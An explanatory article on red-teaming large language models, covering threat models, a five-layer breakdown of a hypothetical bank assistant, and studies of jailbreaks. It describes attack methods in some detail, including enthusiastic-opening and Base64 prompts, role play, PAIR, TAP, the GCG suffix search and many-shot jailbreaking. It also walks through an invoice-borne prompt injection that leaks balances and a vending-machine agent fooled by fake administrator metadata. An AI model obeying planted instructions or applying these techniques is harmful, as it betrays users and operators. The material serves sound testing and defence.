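# Red-team testing of large language models, layer by layer

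## What red-team testing is and what it is aimed at

Red-team testing means attacking one's own system, or a client's, as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. When the target is built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the attack may be as simple as a cleverly worded message. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The entry adds that testers often work under controlled conditions and with the people who built the system. *Glossary of Terms*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, keeps that wording and adds that dedicated teams usually do the testing. The flaws it lists include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and ways the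 system could be misused.

### The system under attack

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write, software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Numbers called weights, often many billions of them, define the function. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The pretrained model continues text and does little else, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

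Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of material so that it answers like an assistant and declines certain requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights to make replies that the second scores highly more likely. Refusals learned this way are strong tendencies rather than rules written by a programmer, and an unusual enough request may not trigger them.

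Few people use a language model without other software around it. Suppose a bank puts a help assistant on its website. The bank rents a fine-tuned model from a developer and begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to be polite, discuss only banking and never refund more than a set amount. Filters, usually smaller separate programs, screen what customers type and what the model answers. When a customer asks about card fees, retrieval software searches the bank's documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The assistant also has tools, including one for paying refunds. The model can only produce text, but if that text contains a request in the right format, ordinary software pays the refund.

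The bank's instructions, the customer's message, the retrieved passages and the replies from tools all reach the model as one stream of tokens. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the system prompt priority over the customer's message, and the customer's message priority over retrieved documents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Following it is also a trained tendency, and much red-team testing consists of finding inputs that make the model violate it.

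*Defining LLM Red Teaming*, by NVIDIA's red-teamers, divides the work into two kinds. Security red teaming looks for damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as the assistant revealing another customer's balance or paying out money the bank does not owe. Content-based red teaming looks for outputs that go against the operator's expectations, such as abuse, illegal advice or a promise the bank never authorised. The first needs security engineers, and the second often needs lawyers or ethicists. The system is tested layer by layer because each part has its own weak points and owner.

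### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark tests every model with the same fixed prompts, so the scores can be compared. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator, gives the example of a safety benchmark from the ML Commons consortium with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red-teamers instead write prompts for the particular system they are testing and change their approach when they find a weakness. Ofcom counts this adaptability among the method's main advantages but notes that it makes the results of different exercises hard to compare. Developers can patch a model against a benchmark's public prompts, so, as NVIDIA points out, a perfect score does not show that the model is secure.

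Penetration testers look for conventional software flaws. At the bank, they would try weak passwords, look for unpatched servers, and check whether someone can call the refund function without logging in. They would not normally check whether a customer with a plausible story can get the assistant to call it for him. The red team tests for that, although a thorough red team also examines the software around the model.

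A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, such as how many hard chemistry questions it answers correctly, so the evaluators have reason to help it. A red team tests whether an outsider can get those answers from a model whose developer trained it to withhold them. Red teaming can also be the capability being evaluated. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark of 70 black-box challenges that measures how well models attack other AI systems. The best model tested solved 61% of them.

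Usage is looser than these distinctions suggest. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that people use the term for all AI testing when it names only one phase, and warns that this would leave a legal duty to "red-team" wide open to interpretation. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, also treats red teaming as a subset of testing and evaluation, but defines it as evaluation by third parties. Taken literally, that definition would exclude the in-house teams at Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, which do some of the best-known work.

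### Threat models and access

Before testing the bank's assistant, testers must choose a threat model, which states who is attacking, what access and budget they have, and what they want. The attacker could be a bored customer with a chat window and an hour to spare, a fraudster with a script that sends ten thousand messages, or a merchant who never talks to the assistant but can put text into an invoice that it will read. The assistant may resist the customer but fail against the merchant, so a test result is of little use to the bank without its threat model.

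Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI give an exact statement of this kind for an automated attacker they built. The attacker could alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files while the target worked. It typically saw the user's latest message and could query the target a limited number of times. It could not edit privileged files, such as the one that holds the user's standing instructions. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke these limits, because an attacker in training will otherwise learn to win by editing things that no real outsider could reach.

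Access comes in two main kinds. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, like a customer at the chat window. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the weights and internal calculations, and can search for a working attack numerically by computing how each small change to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights has white-box access to it. Many cases fall in between. Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker's access as black-box, but the attacker often received the probabilities that the target assigned to its tokens and sometimes a full record of what the target did after reading the attack, neither of which the bank's customers would see.

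### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a model never to give away the ending of a novel. When a reader asks how the book ends, the model declines. The reader then asks it to play a librarian who mumbles about last chapters in her sleep, and the model gives the ending away.

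In prompt injection, a system treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. For example, a recipe page might include a sentence telling AI assistants to answer in rhyme. A cook who asks her assistant to summarise the page then gets a poem, even though the page's writer never interacted with her assistant. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives in retrieved or tool content. The user is the victim here, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

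Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people keep using the term for jailbreaks (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaks subvert the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. He took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that exploits the same kind of joining. The two categories still overlap. Wallace and colleagues also describe direct prompt injection, in which a user's own message overrides the developer's instructions, and a customer who persuades a bank's assistant to exceed its refund limit fits both that description and the definition of a jailbreak. The usual measure for either kind of attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of targets,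 on which an attack succeeds. An ASR figure is of little use unless its author states which share it measures.

### From war games to automated attackers

Red teams began as a military exercise. In American war games of the 1960s, the red team played the Soviet Union and the blue team played the United States, so that planners would look at their plans as an enemy would. The practice then spread to computer security, where red teams are hired to break into systems. Microsoft set up a red team for AI systems in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

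Two 2022 papers set the pattern for red-teaming language models, one using a model as the attacker and the other using people. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write test questions, another to answer them, and a classifier (a model trained to recognise offensive text) to pick out the failures. To generate questions, the researchers gave the attacking model the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion weights. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%. The questions in that run were less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible" because the attacker repeatedly asked what the chatbot would do if it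 were invisible.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot behave badly. They collected 38,961 attacks, about four-fifths of them from some 50 workers. The workers did not know which of four kinds of model they faced: a plain one, one prompted with examples of good behaviour, one that drafted sixteen replies and showed only the least harmful, or one trained with RLHF. The RLHF models became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, but the others showed no such trend. The models that drafted sixteen replies were the hardest to break, but they tended to evade questions, which would make them poor assistants. The prompted models did not do significantly better than the plain ones, although prompting had looked like an effective safeguard in the group's earlier tests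 with fixed questions.

Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone who could write could attack a model. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were doing this, in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the most active posters of jailbreaks online and asked each for further names. The activity had no settled name. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others spoke of alchemy or spellcasting, while one compared it to "hacking at something with a machete".

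The researchers drew five traits of red teaming from the interviews: people seek out a model's limits, act without malice, work by hand, borrow freely from one another, and have an "alchemist mindset", a readiness to mix things and see what happens without a theory of why. Most people working outside a professional team spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Attacks that worked one day often failed the next because developers kept updating the models.

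Inie and colleagues chose to study people who wrote their own prompts, although automated attacks, including Perez and colleagues', already existed. Their work is good evidence of how skilled people explored these models at the time, but weak evidence that the exploring has to be done "by hand". For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) later interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets of attack prompts. Twenty of them described red teaming as a search through the space of possible prompts, judged by coverage, diversity and attack success rate. Nineteen worked only with single prompts, not conversations. The findings differ partly because the later study interviewed mostly doctoral students (15 of the 22), but also because the tools had changed.

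*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) illustrates the scale that automation allows. An attacking model worked through 7,826 harmful requests in hundreds of thousands of attempts, with no human expert involved. Five judge models from different vendors then reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them confirmed it. The confirmed successes were 1,315 harmful replies from Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1.

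*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that such campaigns also make red teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) combines the two by design. It generates attacks on AI agents automatically, then freezes a selection of them as a fixed test for comparing agents.

OpenAI's GPT-Red works more like a human tester. It drafts an attack, tries it on the target, and revises it based on the response. Wallace and colleagues trained it against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. They rewarded GPT-Red when an attack succeeded, and a defender when it resisted the attack and still finished its task. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red broke the target model substantially more often than human red-teamers had. The researchers say people may still think of scenarios, or whole classes of attack, that GPT-Red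 would miss.

They also tested GPT-Red on a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office, where an AI agent talks to customers, orders stock and changes prices. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. Its message included fake metadata that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. A bank assistant with a refund tool is the same kind of target, but with more money at risk.

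## Dividing a language model system into layers

A red team divides a system into layers so that each finding reaches someone who can act on it. A layer is a part of the system, or a stage of its life cycle, with its own point of attack, its own attacker and its own person or team responsible for fixes. The bank's assistant can be divided into five layers: input, training, model, output and deployment. An attack belongs to the layer where it enters, even when the damage appears elsewhere.

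### The five layers

The input layer consists of what the user sends, including attached files and pictures. The attacker is the user, and the usual attack is a jailbreak. A tester needs only an ordinary customer account, although a high message limit saves time. The developer can train the model to refuse more reliably. The bank can also rewrite its system prompt, which takes minutes, but the new wording helps only as far as the model obeys it.

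The training layer covers all the material that shapes the weights, from web pages gathered for pretraining to human rankings of replies for RLHF. An attacker needs a way to add to this material, such as owning a website that the developer copies or working as one of the people who rank replies. To test this layer, a tester adds material to the training data, trains a model on it and looks for the effect, which requires either the developer's cooperation or an open model. Whoever did the training is responsible for repairs. This is normally the developer, but a bank that fine-tunes its rented model on old customer chats is responsible for that part of the training.

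At the model layer, training is finished and the attacker tries to extract something from the weights, such as a working copy of the model or passages it memorised. A rival company could attempt either with a script. Testers can learn a good deal from black-box access if they can send many queries, but they need white-box access to examine the weights themselves. To defend against these attacks, the developer can retrain the model or stop returning token probabilities, and the service operator can limit the number of queries.

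The output layer contains the filter that screens the model's finished reply and the software that displays the reply or passes it on. It also includes the filter on incoming messages, even though that filter runs before the model, because the two filters form one safeguard pipeline and an attack usually has to pass both. The attacker may be a user who wants a forbidden answer, or an outsider who wants the reply to carry a harmful link to somebody else. Testers need access to the complete product with its filters switched on, and preferably to the filters' logs. Whoever runs the filters and the display software can fix them, which may be the bank, the developer or both.

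The deployment layer is everything the operator connects to the model: its documents and tools, any memory it keeps between conversations, and the permissions that govern them. The typical attacker is the merchant with the invoice. Testers need a copy of the assistant with working tools, dummy accounts and a way to plant documents. The bank can fix most flaws in this layer itself, for example by making the refund software reject any sum above the limit.

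The input and deployment layers differ in how text enters the system. The text of a merchant's invoice enters at the input layer if a customer attaches the invoice to a message, and at the deployment layer if the assistant's own search finds it.

### How published schemes divide the same system

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, has published two schemes: the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) and the *AI Testing Guide* (November 2025), which it lists as an incubator project. Two academic papers follow the life cycle of a model instead. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attacks into eight stages. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 stages, grouped into four layers. The second paper also compares its model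 with NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that it describes as having only two phases.

| Scheme | Parts | What it separates | What it merges or omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers | Input, training, model, output, deployment | Users' messages from retrieved text; the model's reply from its handling | Merges retrieval with tools, and all kinds of training; omits distribution |
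| OWASP's red teaming guide | Model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment, runtime behaviour analysis | The model on its own from its behaviour in use | Has no area of its own for training data |
| OWASP's AI Testing Guide | Application, model, infrastructure, data | Data from the model that learns from it | Merges messages, retrieved text and replies under "application" |
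| NIST AI 100-2 | Training, deployment | Attacks before release from attacks after it | Merges everything before release |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Data collection, pretraining, alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tools and agents, maintenance | Retrieval from tool use; three steps of training | Merges input with output |
| Batzolis and colleagues | Data (6 stages), model (9), distribution (5), application (12) | Input checks from output filters; permissions from retrieval; a model's retirement from its use | Merges little, at the price of complexity |

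The schemes disagree most about training. Batzolis and colleagues even separate fine-tuning on example replies from alignment, the later step that includes RLHF, because different people can corrupt each one. Whoever prepares the example replies can plant instructions in them, and whoever ranks replies can falsify the rankings. That distinction would be useful to a developer investigating a poisoned model, but the bank couldn't act on it because it rents its model.

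The five layers also leave out distribution, the transfer of a model's files from developer to operator, which both life-cycle papers treat separately. Batzolis and colleagues cite attacks in 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that exploited the format of the model files. Such a file can run hidden code when someone loads it, however well the model was trained. An organisation that downloads open models should therefore treat distribution as a sixth layer. When an organisation uses a model only through the developer's service, the developer bears most of this risk.

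The five-part scheme puts retrieval and tools in one layer because the same outsider can attack both and the same operator has to repair them. Specialists may want a finer division. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a set of working instructions, splits a retrieval system alone into five parts: taking documents in, indexing them, finding them, inserting them into the prompt, and generating the answer. By contrast, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang have no output stage and list output checks among the defences for prompting. That hides a difference in ownership, since the bank can replace a weak output filter without changing the model.

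Batzolis and colleagues draw a boundary wherever the attacker, the exposed material or the kind of access changes. The five layers follow nearly the same rule but divide the system more coarsely. Their model has 53 units, including its additional categories for operations and governance. They concede that this is a lot to keep in mind and suggest that organisations adopt the four main layers first. They built the model from existing literature and did not measure its use in practice, so its finer detail is not evidence that a team using it would find more failures.

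### Entry, failure and harm

Suppose the bank's assistant can search a customer's invoices and look up account balances. A merchant adds a sentence to one of his invoices that is addressed to AI assistants. Weeks later, a customer asks about that invoice, and the retrieval software adds the passage containing the sentence to the model's input. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and calls the balance tool. It then writes a reply that embeds a picture from the merchant's website, with the balance in the picture's web address. The customer's browser loads the picture automatically, which sends the balance to the merchant.

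The attack entered at the deployment layer, through a retrieved document. The failure happened at the model layer, where the model followed text it should only have read. The harm occurred at the output layer, when the chat window displayed a link it should have blocked. If the merchant had asked for a refund instead, the entry and the failure would have been the same, but the harm would have occurred at the deployment layer, where the payment software would have paid it out.

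Filing this attack under one layer can lead to a poor repair. If it is filed only under "deployment", the bank might just clean its invoices. If it is filed only under "output", the bank might block external images, which would stop the leak but leave the refund attack working. Testers should record all three places for every finding. They may need to name more than one failure, because in the refund version the model followed the merchant's instructions and the payment software also failed to check the request.

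OWASP's testing instructions include steps for locating a failure. Testers plant a harmless instruction in a document and load it by the same route as real documents. They confirm that the search returns it before checking whether the model acts on it. They also bypass the model and send requests directly to the software that guards the tools. If a refund above the limit goes through, the bank is missing a check, however well the model behaves. OWASP applies the same reasoning to privacy. A search that returns another customer's document has failed even if the model declines to use it, because the document has already gone where it should not.

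Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reached a similar conclusion from the literature. They give the example of a poisoned document whose hidden instruction exposes the system prompt and calls a tool with too many privileges. Because many attacks combine techniques in this way, they describe each attack in several separate fields, including the stage, the attacker's capability and the mechanism, rather than treating attack names as exclusive categories.

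### Microsoft's threat model and lessons

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team records attacks. The team's threat model has five parts: the system under test, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. In one example, a scammer emails a hidden instruction to someone whose assistant summarises email, and the assistant puts a malicious link in the summary. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. Weakness and impact correspond to the places of failure and harm. The threat model has no separate field for the point of entry, but a reader can usually infer it from the technique.

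The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, and Microsoft's team plays both. When planning an operation, the team starts with the harm that would matter most and works back to the routes an attacker could take. The same model needs different tests in different jobs, because it poses a much greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction.

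By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including models and full applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from this work. Testers should understand what a system can do and where people use it. They can often break it without advanced mathematics, and they should not mistake red teaming for benchmarking. Automation helps them cover more ground, but human judgement remains crucial. Harms such as offensive or dangerous content are common and hard to measure. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones, and securing them is never finished.

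The lesson about mathematics is the most relevant to layers. In the team's experience, simple handwritten attacks often worked as well as numerical white-box attacks, or better. One model that accepted pictures usually refused a harmful request in typed text but often complied when the testers wrote the request across an image. In another operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the system write a script that called those functions. Running the script extracted private user data, which a test of the model alone could not have shown.

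Bullwinkel and colleagues draw these lessons from experience with one company's products and do not report a controlled comparison of simple and mathematical attacks. Their advice on capability is easier to check. A small model that cannot read base64 (text encoded as a string of letters and digits) will not follow instructions written in it, so testing that model with encoded attacks wastes effort.

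### A test plan for the bank assistant

A small plan for the bank could have one row for each layer. The plan assumes that the bank fine-tunes its rented model on old customer chats, so the bank has something to test at the training and model layers.

| Layer | Attacker | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A customer with an evening to spare | Hold long conversations that press for a refund above the limit | Transcripts, the share of conversations that succeeded, and the refund log |
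| Training | Someone who slips false examples into the old chats | Add harmless examples containing a marker word to a copy of the chats, fine-tune on it, and compare the result with a clean version | Both versions' replies to the same questions, with and without the marker |
| Model | A fraudster with a script | Put invented account numbers into the chats for a test version, then try to recover them with ordinary queries | Any invented number in a reply, and the number of queries before the service cut the script off |
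| Output | An outsider who wants customers to open his link | Feed prepared replies, some harmful and some harmless, straight into the filter and the chat window | The filter's decision on each reply, and every outside address that the browser contacted |
| Deployment | A merchant who can write on an invoice | Load an invoice with a harmless instruction by the normal route; separately, ask the refund software directly for too large a sum | Search results, the log of tool calls, and the balance of a dummy account |

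Before any attack, the testers should check that each safeguard works in normal use. OWASP points out that otherwise they cannot tell a safeguard that failed under attack from one that never worked. They should also use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live assistant. Attacks on the whole assistant should go through its usual entry point, so that the filters can block them.

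Testers should run each attack several times, because the model's replies vary, and report a success rate instead of a single pass or fail. They should test single messages and long conversations separately, since an attack that fails on the first turn may succeed by the tenth. The logs are better evidence of the assistant's actions than its reply, which may announce a refund that the payment software never made or omit one that it did make.

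This plan does not cover pretraining because the bank has no access to it. OWASP advises testers to report such gaps as findings. The bank could ask the developer what tests it ran on its pretraining data and record the answer or the lack of one.

### Who can test which layer

Outside testers usually reach only the input, output and deployment layers. A researcher with a customer account can send messages, study the replies and perhaps plant a document for the assistant to find. He can also query the model layer from outside, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial systems do not give the full access that white-box attacks need. The training layer is even harder to test, because he can publish a web page and hope that the developer collects it, but he cannot train the same model without the page for comparison.

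Attackers face fewer limits than this researcher does. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven kinds of attacker, including suppliers who can tamper with model files and insiders who can read logs or change settings. They add that an attacker may gain access in steps. Someone might begin as an ordinary user, poison a public web page, wait for an assistant to retrieve it, and use the assistant's behaviour to get further in. So even if an outside test finds nothing, it has not tested what several of these attackers could do.

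The bank has access that outsiders lack, but it cannot see the choices behind its rented model. Batzolis and colleagues describe this imbalance under the European Union's AI Act, where an organisation that deploys a system takes on duties such as human oversight and logging but typically cannot see the earlier decisions that the system's safety depends on.

They found a similar pattern when they mapped 33 provisions from the AI Act, a voluntary NIST framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 onto the life cycle. They classified each provision by whether it shapes a decision or produces evidence, such as documents and logs. Ten of the 11 provisions that apply to data and model development shape decisions, while all 22 that apply from release onwards produce evidence. So a company could complete all the later paperwork without any outsider having verified how it chose its training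 data.

Batzolis and colleagues call this mapping interpretive, and other analysts might place some provisions differently. The split also follows partly from the definitions, since their examples of decisions, such as selecting data and choosing an alignment strategy, all come early in a model's life. But however the provisions are classified, poisoned data has already affected the weights by the time a finished product reaches an outside tester.

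Outside auditors could in principle examine deeper layers of the system. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four levels of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of the board receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

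In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

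The companies have made no public commitment about which layers the auditors will see. The promised controls extend to training, so a thorough auditor would need to examine training data and records as well as the finished product. But the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) explains for the Brookings Institution in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*.

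Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also leaves open who may conduct the assessments, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules. Still, she gives a plausible example in which an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, and customers take it as approval of the whole system. An auditor who receives only the finished product will have little more access to the training layer than the researcher with a customer account.

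## Jailbreaks at the input layer

The classic jailbreak experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced most of the models involved. The success rates are therefore out of date, but testers still use the same mechanisms.

### Why jailbreaks are possible

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and an attacker can write a message that sets refusal against the other two. For example, suppose a model must not give away the ending of a novel. A reader asks for the ending and tells the model to begin its reply with a sentence of delighted agreement. The model follows that instruction because it looks harmless. Text that starts this way rarely turns into a refusal,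 so the model goes on to give the ending away.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a question in Morse code even though nobody trained it to refuse questions in that form.

The researchers tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-team work. On GPT-4, prescribing an enthusiastic opening produced forbidden answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% for "Hello!". Requests encoded in Base64 succeeded 34% of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, so GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable to this attack. Combinations of techniques worked best, and one succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

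Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem of jailbreaks. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, and each new ability gives attackers another kind of input that safety training may not have covered. They also argued that a safeguard must be about as capable as the model it protects, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a request written in it.

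They could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, so their evidence is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not sufficiently understood. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, offer some support. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b mostly resisted one technique on its own, but the technique succeeded much more often when they combined it with others. They infer that safety training had not covered the combinations, but they also suggest that several simultaneous tasks overload the model's reasoning about safety. Their small experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

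Other attacks suggest that jailbreaks have additional causes. Models pick up patterns of behaviour from the prompt, and whether a model refuses is partly a matter of chance.

### Role play and unusual encodings

In a role-play attack, a person asks the model to play a character who has no restrictions. Reframing presents the request as fiction, research or teaching. Both exploit competing objectives, because the model has learned to stay in character and to help students. In Wei and colleagues' tests, one popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4. It never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. That training did little against other kinds of attack, since the best combination of attacks without role play still succeeded on 84% of requests to Claude.

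Attackers can exploit mismatched generalisation by writing a request in a cipher, swapping letters for numbers, or translating it into a language that safety training barely covered. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* that GPT-4 once refused a set of harmful requests in English but engaged with them in translation. Not every cipher helps the attacker. When Wei and colleagues used ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, 91% of Claude's replies were too confused or off-topic to count as either a refusal or an answer.

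### Rewriting by another model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method that uses a second language model to write the jailbreak prompts. This attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. If it is not, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new version. The researchers ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel and allowed up to three versions of the prompt in each, so no request took more than 90 queries.

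PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of 100 harmful requests. Ten of the most popular human-written templates from a jailbreak-sharing site averaged 3% on the same model, perhaps because OpenAI had already seen them. PAIR succeeded on 4% of the requests with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. These figures may be too low, because Chao and colleagues deliberately chose a strict judge. In a trial, it rarely classified harmless answers as harmful, but it missed 47% of real jailbreaks.

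*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a method called TAP. In each round, the attacking model writes several variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, scores the target's answers to the rest, and keeps the best prompts for the next round. TAP broke GPT-4 on 90% of requests with about 29 queries each, while the best earlier method broke it on 60% with about 38. With only one variation per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the discarding step, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Newer tools still build on TAP, including the one in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026).

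Zymet and colleagues automated the choice of tactics as well. They began with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics that earlier researchers had collected from the internet. These can be combined in trillions of ways. During the attack, a small neural network learned which combinations were likely to work and passed those to the attacking model. Against Llama-3.3-70B, 18.3% of 10,000 attempts succeeded when the combinations were random, and 55.8% when the network chose them. A version of the network that explored more widely had a success rate of only 24.7%. Perez and colleagues had found a similar trade-off between variety and success in 2022, when their attacking model became more successful but kept asking about invisibility.

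### Searching for strings of tokens

The attacks described so far produce prompts that a person could read. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, instead searched numerically for a string of tokens to add to the end of a request. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the request unchanged and looks for the suffix that makes a compliant opening most probable. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *y* an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, GCG tries to minimise

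L(*s*) = −log p(*y* | *x*, *s*).

The probability p is the product of the model's probabilities for each token of the opening, so a smaller L means a more probable opening. Like the delighted agreement above, the attack relies on the fact that a model usually continues to comply once it has started. The opening also repeats the request, because otherwise the search could succeed with a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless.

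GCG starts from a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens. At each step it uses the gradient to estimate how L would change if a given token changed, and shortlists 256 promising replacements for each position. It then picks 512 single-token changes at random from these shortlists, calculates L exactly for each one, and keeps the best. After 500 steps it has evaluated the model about 256,000 times. Computing the gradient requires white-box access.

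Zou and colleagues produced a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, by adding up the losses for 25 requests and searching for a single suffix that lowered the total. A suffix found this way worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna, a small open chatbot, and on 84 of 100 to Llama 2. They then optimised suffixes on several open models at once and tried them on closed ones. At least one of these suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. For GPT-4, the paper gives 46.9% in its results table and 53.6% in its text.

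The suffixes may have transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. But running the search for longer eventually made the suffixes less effective against other models, because they overfitted to the models used in the search. GCG suffixes from Vicuna succeeded only 4% of the time when Chao and colleagues tried them on a later version of GPT-4. The suffixes also look like gibberish, so a filter that flags improbable text can catch them.

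GPT-3.5 still refused some requests after the search. One of the researchers reworded these by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

### Many examples and random variation

Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the attacker's real question at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues used hundreds of these conversations in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). The attack had only just become practical because models could now accept much longer prompts. In early 2023 a model could take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and a year later some could take in a million.

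A model shown a handful of such conversations still refuses, but it becomes more likely to comply as the number grows. The trend follows a power law. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the negative log-probability of the harmful answer falls in a straight line as examples are added. Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve, according to Anthropic's summary of its paper *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). This suggests that the attack uses in-context learning, a model's ordinary ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. One could call this a case of competing objectives, since pretraining rewards a model for continuing patterns. But unlike Wei and colleagues' account, in-context learning also explains why the attack often needs fewer examples on larger models, which tend to learn better from examples.

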